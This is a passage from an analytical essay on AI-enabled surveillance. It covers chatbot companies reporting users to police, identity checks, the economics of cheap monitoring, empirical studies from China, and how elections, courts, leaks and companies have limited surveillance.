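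British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that September. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP [the federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). Its attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). OpenAI is separately fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

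A call to the police might well have helped, but they already knew the household. They had visited several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report about the chats could have led them to look again, or they could have just added it to their existing file. Hindsight also makes the threshold for reporting look easier to set than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

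OpenAI's critics objected to who made the decision as much as to the decision itself. The health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *OpenAI's Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that the company offered its own changes, including direct reports to the police and a review of accounts it had already flagged, to head off government oversight. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it would keep its promises, and called for enforceable duties instead.

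### The Florida arrest

In late September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that she wrote again the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, employees judged the threat credible, and the company told the police.

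Officers arrested her at home without incident. She faces a felony charge of making written threats, which carries a sentence of up to 15 years. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Anthropic's published policy allows it to disclose information without a legal order in an emergency if it believes doing so may prevent imminent injury or death.

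| | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the chat | June 2025 | September 2026 |
| Employees review it | They discuss telling the police, and managers decide against it | They judge the threat credible |
| Company acts | Bans the account | Tells the police |
| What follows | The user kills eight people eight months later | Police arrest the user, and no attack takes place |

Nobody can tell whether the Florida woman would have attacked anyone. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, so her case may depend on whether users should expect a company's employees to read their chats. As more people learn that employees do read them, fewer will confide in a chatbot. Police could then miss some useful warnings, and some troubled people could lose the only place where they talk about their problems.

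Publicly known reports to police about AI conversations remain uncommon. According to a headline in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), the Florida woman's conversation is at least the third of its kind to reach police since August.

### Identity checks and demands for chats

The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows why companies want to know who their users are. A ban does little if the user can sign up again with a new email address. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification before they can use its most advanced models in their own software. In 2026 it began offering security researchers who prove their identity fuller access to its models' hacking abilities. These checks work like a licence that only people who want the riskier abilities need, while most people can use the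 ordinary product without one.

Identity checks on every user would make bans more effective, but they would also attach a name to everything people ask, and governments could then demand the records. Police usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's data. Abdalla describes the reverse, in which they start with a prompt and ask the company who wrote it. In one American case, a ChatGPT user had shared some prompts with an undercover FBI officer in an anonymous chat, and the government used them to have OpenAI identify the user. That request was narrow and helped solve a serious child safety case, but police could use the same method to identify everyone who had asked about a protest or abortion.

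A company can give the state only the data it has kept, but courts can order it to keep more. For several months in 2025, an American judge hearing a copyright case required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

### What governments require

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content or behave harmfully, and to take emergency measures in crises. A new commission would audit and penalise the companies. They would also have to be open about when they report users in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. "Emergency measures" could mean anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police, so what companies must do in a crisis would depend largely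 on how regulators interpret the term.

Under the bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, each social media company would have to disclose what criteria it uses, "if any", to decide whether to tell police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. The bill would not set a threshold for these reports. Each company would also have to tell the commission how many such reports it made and to which police forces.

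The minister responsible for the bill cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a parliamentary committee in late November, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). An earlier version had died in 2025, and the government was already expected to bring it back before the shooting, as Geist explains in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). The shooting mainly increased the pressure to cover chatbots. The attacker used guns, which AI had not made any easier to get, so this was not a case of spreading destructive capability. The difference AI made was that a company had seen warning signs that might otherwise have stayed in a notebook.

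Australia has concentrated on protecting children. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companies that offer AI companions must check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations, and must keep material that encourages suicide or self-harm away from children. The checks cover adults too, because companies cannot otherwise tell which users are children.

China goes much further. Under rules that took effect in 2023, companies offering services that generate text, images or sound must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. They must review both what users enter and what the service produces, keep records, and report illegal content to the authorities, including anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The state decides what Chinese companies look for and receives the results, though their software may be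 much the same as that of American companies.

Some governments regulate AI developers rather than users. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not create a record of what individual users ask.

### Whether this is mass surveillance

The big chatbot companies carry out a form of mass surveillance, because they scan every user's conversations whether or not they suspect that user of anything. They scan more intimate material than most surveillance programmes have, because people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine.

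Scanning by AI companies differs a good deal from the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The companies look for a limited set of harms, and nearly everything they scan never reaches an official. Users in most democracies can also switch to another company, although they gain little if every company scans. A person who is scanned but not flagged loses some privacy but is in no danger of arrest. This difference from a government database could easily disappear, because a company can add to its list of harms, including at a government's request.

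After Tumbler Ridge, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the Canadian government to immediately bring chatbots under its planned online harms law. If such a law required companies to report dangerous users, they would have a strong reason to report too many people, and their scanning would differ much less from state surveillance.

Suppose a company must pay a $10 million penalty if it fails to report someone who later attacks, and each report costs it $100 to file. It saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is greater than one in 100,000. For users just above that threshold, the police would receive nearly 100,000 reports for each attacker. A narrower duty, or a penalty for careless reports, would make companies more selective.

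American law on child abuse images offers a partial precedent. Companies must report images they find, but they do not have to look for them. Even so, the national clearing house received more than 20 million reports in 2024. Many concerned known illegal images, which software can recognise far more reliably than it can predict who will commit murder.

The distinction between looking and reporting also matters under constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not a company that chooses to inspect its own service. If a law forced companies to search every chat for evidence of crime, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state and require warrants. Canada's constitution also protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this right among those the bill may affect.

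### Models on people's own machines

None of this monitoring covers someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, because no company logs the conversation. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. The largest need expensive hardware, which a user can rent from a cloud company. The cloud company normally sees who is paying but not what they ask the model.

Careful attackers have the most reason to switch to open models that nobody can monitor, so the attackers caught by monitoring will increasingly be careless ones. Monitoring still has some value, since lone attackers are often bad at keeping secrets and most people use whatever is convenient. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge returned to ChatGPT after being banned instead of looking for a model that nobody could monitor. But as open models improve, careful people give up less by switching to them, which reduces what a government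 can gain by tightening the rules for companies.

To keep monitoring how people use AI, a government would have to regulate the models or the computers that run them. It could forbid developers to publish dangerous models, but it could not recall copies people already have, and many of the best published models come from developers in China. It could require computers to check what people ask the models, but the EU has already rejected a similar plan for checking messages on phones.

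The cost comparison implies that states will turn to mass surveillance once a technology has no chokepoint. A model on a home computer has none, but an attack that uses it may still have one. A model cannot supply the DNA for a biological weapon, and a company that screens DNA orders will see the same request whichever model helped write it. Hacking requires no such supplier, so as open models improve, defenders will have to rely mainly on fixing flaws in their software before attackers exploit them.

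## Cheap surveillance as a cause of its own

An AI model that helps a hacker search software for flaws can also help a police force search a city's camera footage. Governments may expand surveillance because it has become cheap and politically useful, even if individuals are no more dangerous than before. Suppose an official thinks watching an ordinary resident is worth $5 a year in solved crimes and prevented protests. The official would watch only a few suspects if surveillance cost $1,000 per resident each year, but would watch everyone if it cost $1.

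DNA screening and faster software repairs should reduce the pressure for surveillance if fear of dangerous individuals drives it, but they will make little difference if low cost drives it.

### Why the two causes look alike

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model an authoritarian government and an opposition group that both benefit from new technology. Phones and social media make it cheaper for opponents to organise, and also cheaper for the government to find them before they do. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression such as surveillance, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising:

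Chance that the government falls = (1 − S(r)) × G(p)

In Dragu and Lupu's model, S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it can organise, and G(p) is the chance that the opposition wins if the government fails to stop it. They prove that better technology increases preventive repression even if it helps only the opposition, because a government that expects a stronger challenge tries harder to prevent it.

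A simple version sets S(r) = r and G(p) = p, with effort costing the government cr²/2 and the opposition kp²/2. Each side then does best, given what the other does, when r = p/c and p = (1 − r)/k. If c and k both start at 2, halving them gives these results:

| | Chance that the government stops the opposition early | Chance that the opposition wins if not stopped | Chance that the government falls |
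|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Only the opposition's costs halve | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Only the government's costs halve | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Repression rises by the same amount whether technology makes it easier for the opposition to organise or for the state to repress, so a researcher who measured only repression could not tell which was the cause. The researcher could tell from the opposition's effort, which rises when organising gets easier and falls when repression does. But AI makes both easier, so the opposition's effort can rise or fall.

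Dragu and Lupu note that models of terrorism prevention have a similar structure. If attackers' new abilities were the main cause of surveillance, attempted attacks should rise with surveillance, but if cheap surveillance were the main cause, attempts should fall. Attempts are hard to count, so other evidence is useful. A government that faces more dangerous individuals has a reason to spend more on every kind of protection, including hardening and chokepoint control, whereas cheaper surveillance is a reason to buy more surveillance and perhaps less of everything else. The choice of targets is also evidence, since officials who justify a system by the danger of bombers should not use it mostly to find car thieves.

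The most convincing evidence would come from a case where surveillance reached some places before others for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their residents were. China is close to such a case.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield, a national system of police databases, identity checks, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. The central government paid for most of it and introduced it in phases, so Xu could use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in counties that already had the system with changes in counties that did not yet have it.

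After the first phase, completed in 2005, counties with the system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties that had completed this phase. The second phase put cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each pilot county arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, a large difference given the average of 0.13 across all counties.

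Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone content with public services. Once surveillance identifies those opponents, arresting them costs less. The first-phase results are open to doubt because the counties that finished early were in places that won awards for doing so and may have had unusually keen police. The second phase is better evidence, since the government spread the pilots fairly evenly across provinces and past arrests did not predict which counties it chose. The results suggest that surveillance can increase repression without any new threat, but they don't show why the central government built the system.

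Demand for surveillance also rises after local unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 3 million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. When a prefecture, a unit made up of several counties, had about 18 more incidents, its security bodies signed roughly 0.7 more of these contracts in the next quarter. In statistical terms, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies) in unrest was followed by a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in security purchases.

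Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have increased both unrest and purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather as an instrument, much as Ritter and Conrad used rainfall to study dissent. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Thunder, for instance, matters most on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. This method gave a larger estimate of about 0.38, but the result depends partly on how the procedure randomly splits the data. Over 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler result.

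The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Good protest weather normally brings more unrest, but this effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services. The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and the data omit unrest that reporters never heard about.

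Police demand then improved the technology. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Surveillance can therefore make later surveillance cheaper or better even when danger has not increased. The trigger in this study was political unrest, which threatens officials even if no one involved can build a weapon.

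### The export market

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest increased the chance of a Chinese deal that year by about 7 to 10 percentage points, though the estimate is borderline statistically significant. In such years, these countries also bought more Chinese weapons, but not more Chinese robots or other advanced technology.

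Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI in response to unrest, though they bought more overall, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5 for the other countries. They are richer, so their buying looks more like gradual growth as prices fall than a reaction to threats. However, the study's measure of unrest combines protests with assaults and mass violence, so it cannot show which of these led autocracies to buy.

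Beraja and colleagues also found that only 1 of 21 non-democracies that bought a lot of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in nine.

Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, keeps an index of countries known to use AI for surveillance. The 2022 update, in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022), lists 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. The index covers facial recognition, data-driven policing, social media monitoring and city-wide sensor networks. It records whether a country has such tools but not how heavily officials use them, so a democracy with one police trial counts as much as China.

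Feldstein gives evidence for both explanations. Components have become cheaper, and Chinese state subsidies help companies sell abroad at low prices. He also calls security concerns an important driver, and finds it logical that India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya would invest in surveillance when they face terrorism, insurgency or large refugee inflows. Most of these dangers come from organised groups or long-standing conflicts, so they are weak evidence that states invest in surveillance because individuals have become more powerful.

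### Systems that mislead their owners

Governments often buy surveillance that disappoints them. Feldstein reports that Pakistan put 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, yet total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years. Crime might have risen more without the cameras, and the figures cover the whole province rather than just Lahore. In Kenya, a smart city project had barely started after 13 years. People he spoke to in the Philippines described the government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater".

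*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that such systems can also mislead the governments that rely on them. The base-rate problem is one reason. Citizens also change their slang, routes and apps once they learn what the software looks for. Local officials adjust the numbers to please their superiors, and those numbers look more reliable than they are because they come from a computer.

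During the pandemic, China used health codes to control who could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly abused the system by turning bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, demonstrations against the pandemic controls spread across the country despite the surveillance, and the government soon lifted most of the restrictions. Iran used AI cameras to detect women without a headscarf, but women still defied the rule. When huge protests broke out there in January 2026, Anastasopoulos and Lian write, the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technology.

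They conclude that better AI cannot remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, though a more accurate model can reduce both. Their cases are compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduced protest in Chinese prefectures. Police can use it to identify a few dozen local protesters, but it helps much less when people in many cities protest at once.

Governments may keep buying surveillance systems that barely work, because people may still censor themselves if they believe the systems see everything. But when frightened citizens hide their opinions, the government knows less about how many people oppose it.

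### Cars, faces and visas in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The researchers found that the same features help officials abuse such systems in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. These features include gaps in regulation and users who ignored the safeguards. The researchers had expected the features to differ greatly between the two kinds of state.

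The reasons that officials and companies gave for some recent systems say more about the cause:

| System | Main stated reason | Whether spreading destructive capability played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate readers in American towns | Car theft, burglary and other crime | No |
| Facial-recognition vans in Britain | Finding wanted people | No |
| AI review of visa holders' posts in the United States | Support for terrorist groups | No, officials objected to opinions and associations |
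| Israel's storage of Palestinians' phone calls | Terrorism | Partly, since individuals were the threat, but mostly with old weapons |
| The Pentagon's demand for AI without company limits | Freedom to use it for any lawful purpose | Not in the public argument |

Flock Safety, the largest American plate-reader company, began in 2017 in response to property crime in Atlanta. Its cameras photograph every passing car, and software records the plate, the colour and details such as a roof rack. Police can get an alert when a wanted car passes, or search past records, which the company normally keeps for 30 days. A camera costs around $3,000 a year, so a small town can have 20 for less than one officer costs. Flock has said that its network reads about 20 billion plates a month, or roughly 70 for every vehicle in the country.

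Police found new uses for cheap camera records, and they needed no new laws or equipment because the records already existed. In 2025 journalists found that local police had been running searches on behalf of federal immigration officers, and a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. EFF, the digital rights group, examined logs of more than 12 million searches and found hundreds connected with protests. Such searches were a tiny share of the total, but the towns had not bought the cameras to find these people.

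The network also helps police investigate serious violence. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence used Flock cameras to trace a car that a witness had described. The cameras helped because the police already had a lead, just as the aerial pictures of Iraqi cities helped after a bombing.

British facial-recognition vans have a similarly narrow task. They compare passers-by with a list of wanted people and delete the data of those who do not match. London's police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and reported ten false alerts. These results support Anastasopoulos and Lian's distinction between recognising someone whose picture is already on file, which AI does well, and picking out unknown people who might become dangerous. Success at the first task may encourage governments to try the second,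 and it does not lessen the loss of privacy for the people scanned.

The US government's review of foreigners went further into their political opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. In June the department began telling student visa applicants to make their accounts public. But an immigration official testified in court that summer that investigators had examined more than 5,000 names of student protesters and had taken most of them from a website run by a private pro-Israel group. AI may therefore have mattered less than the publicity suggested. That September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

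### Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon dispute

Israel is the closest recent match to the idea that dangerous individuals lead to mass surveillance. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Former officers traced the approach to a wave of attacks in 2015 by young people unknown to the security services. One commander responded by trying to track everyone, and AI helped analysts search the material.

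These attackers mostly used knives and cars, so the surveillance was not a response to a new weapon. The threat came from unknown individuals, and cloud storage made it affordable to record a whole population. Palestinians in the occupied territories also cannot vote out the government that records them. The surveillance did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier but doubted that Hamas could carry it out. During the attack, Hamas used small drones to disable cameras and communications towers on the border.

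Microsoft withdrew the services involved in September 2025. A larger dispute between a government and its supplier followed in the United States.

Anthropic had supplied its AI models to the Pentagon under a contract worth up to $200 million, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate within the law.

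On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally used for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures while a second case went ahead in Washington. OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. After criticism, it added wording that barred the deliberate use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

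Much of the argument was about what counts as lawful. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. A report for the director of national intelligence, released in 2023, warned that such data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as what agencies collect by spying. Agencies never had enough analysts to read it all, which protected people's privacy where the law did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI removes this protection by assembling scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

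Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon argued that dangerous individuals had made domestic surveillance necessary. They disagreed about who should set the limits once surveillance became cheap. A supplier's refusal is a weak limit if the government can buy a similar model from a competitor. Anthropic also gained publicity from its stand, and nothing made public shows that the Pentagon was planning such a programme.

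## Which institutions change the response

When surveillance is cheap, how far a government takes it depends partly on who can stop that government. Voters, judges, legislators, journalists and technology companies have each stopped or narrowed at least one surveillance programme.

### Elections

Democracies repress their people less than other states do. Political scientists call this the domestic democratic peace, after the older observation that democracies rarely fight one another. The usual explanation is that leaders who abuse voters can lose office, and that people who can vote a government out have less reason to fight it.

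Davenport (2007) studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that electoral participation and competition did the most to reduce human rights violations. But democracy reduced killing, torture and similar abuses more than it reduced restrictions on civil liberties, and political conflict could outweigh democracy's effect.

Surveillance restricts civil liberties, so it falls in the category where democracy protects people less. A wave of attacks with a newly cheap weapon would also be the kind of conflict that weakens this protection further. This is an inference from restrictions on things like speech and association, since nobody was tracking surveillance across 137 countries in those years. Democracy's weaker protection of civil liberties is still striking, because measures of the two overlap, which should have made the protection look especially strong.

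In a *Book Talk* interview about their study of 250 cases of severe repression, Davenport and Appel (2022) said that sanctions, military intervention and international criticism did little to end repression, while democratisation helped. Nobody is sure why democratisation helps. Leaders may fear the voters, or citizens may stop challenging a system they believe in. Davenport also raised the possibility that democracies repress less because they have already got rid of their most radical opponents and so face fewer challengers. If so, their restraint might not last once a single angry person could do great damage.

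Once an abuse has begun, it tends to continue. Conrad and Moore (2010) found in *What Stops the Torture?* that a state that tortures in one year has a 93 percent chance of torturing in the next. If that chance stayed constant, about half of these states would torture in every one of the next ten years. They also found that voting rights and a free press made governments much more likely to stop, but only after violent dissent had ended. States were less likely to stop when more people in government could veto a change, so the checks that make an abuse hard to start also make it hard to end. A sunset clause reverses this effect for surveillance powers, because they expire if the legislature deadlocks, as Section 702 did in June 2026.

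Scrutiny can also change the form that abuse takes. Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* that dictatorships may have tortured more, but that the United States, Britain and France pioneered methods that leave no marks, such as electricity, noise and stress positions. Conrad, Hill and Moore argue in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions* (2018) that courts and elections affect the form of torture differently. Voters often tolerate the torture of people they find threatening, so a leader has more reason to hide it from a powerful judge than from the electorate. They tested this with Amnesty International's allegations, separating torture that scars from torture that does not. The results supported their argument after allowing for cases that Amnesty never heard about.

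Like some methods of torture, surveillance leaves no marks. If the same pressure applies to it, a democracy that faces dangerous individuals is likely to prefer secret monitoring to mass arrests. Nobody has directly tested whether the argument about torture extends to surveillance.

### Courts in Europe

Judges with secure posts can protect people the majority dislikes. Cross-national studies consistently find less abuse in countries with independent courts, competitive elections, a free press and an active civil society, according to *Chicago Police Torture and the Limits of Human Rights Enforcement*. Yet the United States has all four, and the article describes how Chicago detectives tortured more than 100 suspects, most of them Black, from the early 1970s to 1991.

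Europe's dispute over communications data has long tested whether courts can restrain mass surveillance. The EU's 2006 retention law made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for at least six months. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. The court then ruled that national laws also could not require companies to keep everyone's records to fight crime.

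Many governments objected, and in 2020 the court partly relented. Its rulings now depend on how revealing the data is and how serious the danger is. A state facing a genuine threat to national security may require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data. To fight serious crime, it may require them to keep such data only for particular people, places or periods, though it may have them keep everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Since 2024, it may also have companies keep IP addresses to fight any crime, if they store them strictly apart from other data.

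Governments have complied very unevenly. This table draws mostly on two briefings for the European Parliament, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) and *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

| Country | What it does |
|---|---|
| Austria, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia | Have no general retention law for criminal investigations |
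| Germany | Has had no mandatory retention in force since 2010, but the cabinet wants companies to store IP addresses for three months |
| Belgium | Lost two laws after the EU court's rulings, then passed a third in 2022 that keeps data from chosen areas |
| France | Keeps everyone's data under the national security exception |
| Italy | Keeps phone and internet traffic data for up to six years in terrorism and organised crime cases |

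Berthélémy and Lund (2026) write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention plans* that the areas Belgium has chosen for data retention cover almost the entire country, and that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. One scholar cited in the parliamentary briefing says that French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994.

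National courts account for some of the difference. Constitutional courts in Germany, Austria and Slovenia struck down their own countries' laws, while the highest courts in France and Italy accepted their governments' arrangements. A ruling by the EU Court of Justice seems to have had much more effect where a national court was willing to enforce it.

Government resistance may now change the law. On 3 September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, concluded that parts of Belgium's 2022 law break EU rules. But he proposed letting states keep everyone's traffic and location data if companies separate the categories so thoroughly that nobody can combine them to reconstruct someone's life (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026)). The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Berthélémy and Lund, who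 work for digital rights groups, object that he blames the case law for being impractical when the real problem is that the court has kept weakening it. They also note that he had previously persuaded the court to soften its position, partly because governments refused to apply it.

Neither side has much evidence about how useful the records are. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police could not provide reliable figures on how often the records had decided a case. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 countries in which crime fell, but not until at least a year after retention began. Arrests did not seem to explain the fall, which appeared to happen because people felt watched. If so, retention would be least effective against attackers who expect to die.

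The court's 2020 ruling also covers automated searches of everyone's records, such as those France runs with algorithms. A state may order these searches only for national security and for a limited time. It must fix the search criteria in advance rather than let a self-learning model set them, and a person must check every alert. If judges enforce the restriction on self-learning models, states could not use much of modern AI for these searches.

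### Courts in the United States

For decades American judges held that the Constitution did not protect the privacy of information people gave to a bank or a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, ruling five to four that police generally need a warrant to get phone company records that track a suspect's movements over a long period.

Police have also used location data to identify unknown suspects. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, officers got a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them data without names. The officers narrowed the list in stages, and Google then identified three people. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

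In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to such cases. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Justice Elena Kagan answered for the majority that even a short record can reveal a visit to a doctor or a political office, and that Google had repeatedly pressed users to turn tracking on, sometimes warning that their devices would not work correctly without it.

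The vote was six to three, but the decision may change little for Chatrie because the police had a warrant, and courts usually admit evidence that officers collected in good faith even if the warrant turns out to be defective. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects that rule to apply here, and says the decision is important because many other apps record where people go.

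The justices also left open whether a geofence warrant can ever be lawful. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in New Orleans had ruled that the Constitution forbids all such warrants, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The law on keyword searches is even less settled. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no constitutional privacy in their Google searches, according to the lawyer William Fallon. A conversation with a chatbot resembles a search query in some ways and a private diary in others, so judges could treat it like either.

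American police now mostly get warrants for phone location records, as *Carpenter* requires. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that officials demanded from a company, and agencies can still buy similar data from brokers.

### Disclosure and the companies

Courts can rule on surveillance only when someone is able to challenge it. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case against Section 702, 5–4, because the journalists, lawyers and human rights groups suing could not show that the government was monitoring them. Four months later the press published documents from Edward Snowden, including a secret order requiring a phone company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection of these records.

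The leak therefore made a secret programme visible to people with the power to object, which elections and courts had failed to do for years. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection the following month. In October 2015, the European Court of Justice cancelled an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, in a case where an Austrian student relied on Snowden's documents.

In other cases disclosure led governments to legalise what they were doing. Britain set out its bulk surveillance powers openly in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and Germany passed a law that year authorising its foreign intelligence service to intercept internet traffic. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's earlier system had violated the right to privacy, mainly because no independent body approved the interception. But it accepted that states may intercept communications in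 bulk with proper safeguards.

Leaks are also an unreliable check because they depend on one person's willingness to risk prison. That person may reveal legitimate secrets too. Officials said terrorists changed how they communicated after the disclosures, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to verify. Ordinary readers seem to have become more careful as well. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after June 2013.

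Companies reacted faster than legislatures. The Snowden documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the links between Google's data centres, and Google hurried to encrypt them. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that it could no longer unlock customers' phones for the police, which led to the dispute over the San Bernardino attacker's phone. Firms wanted to keep their foreign customers, who had good reason to worry about American spying but could not vote in American elections.

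Google's handling of location data shows how much a company's design choices can matter. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie*, it moved the data from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The change protected every user at once, while the ruling left lower courts to work out what makes a geofence warrant valid.

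But Google could reverse the change at any time. A legislature can also order companies to keep data, as the EU did in 2006, and a company that sells to the government has less reason to resist. Commercial pressure works best when customers care about privacy and can switch to a competitor.

### What frightened people will accept

Surveys have repeatedly found that people who feel threatened accept more surveillance. Darren Davis and Brian Silver interviewed Americans in the months after September 2001 and found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberties for security, however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing to do so than white Americans, even after Davis and Silver accounted for other differences.

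Public opinion can also move quickly. In July 2013, just after the Snowden disclosures, the Pew Research Center found that 47 percent of Americans thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting liberties, while 35 percent thought they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 28 percent thought the policies had gone too far and 56 percent thought they had not gone far enough.

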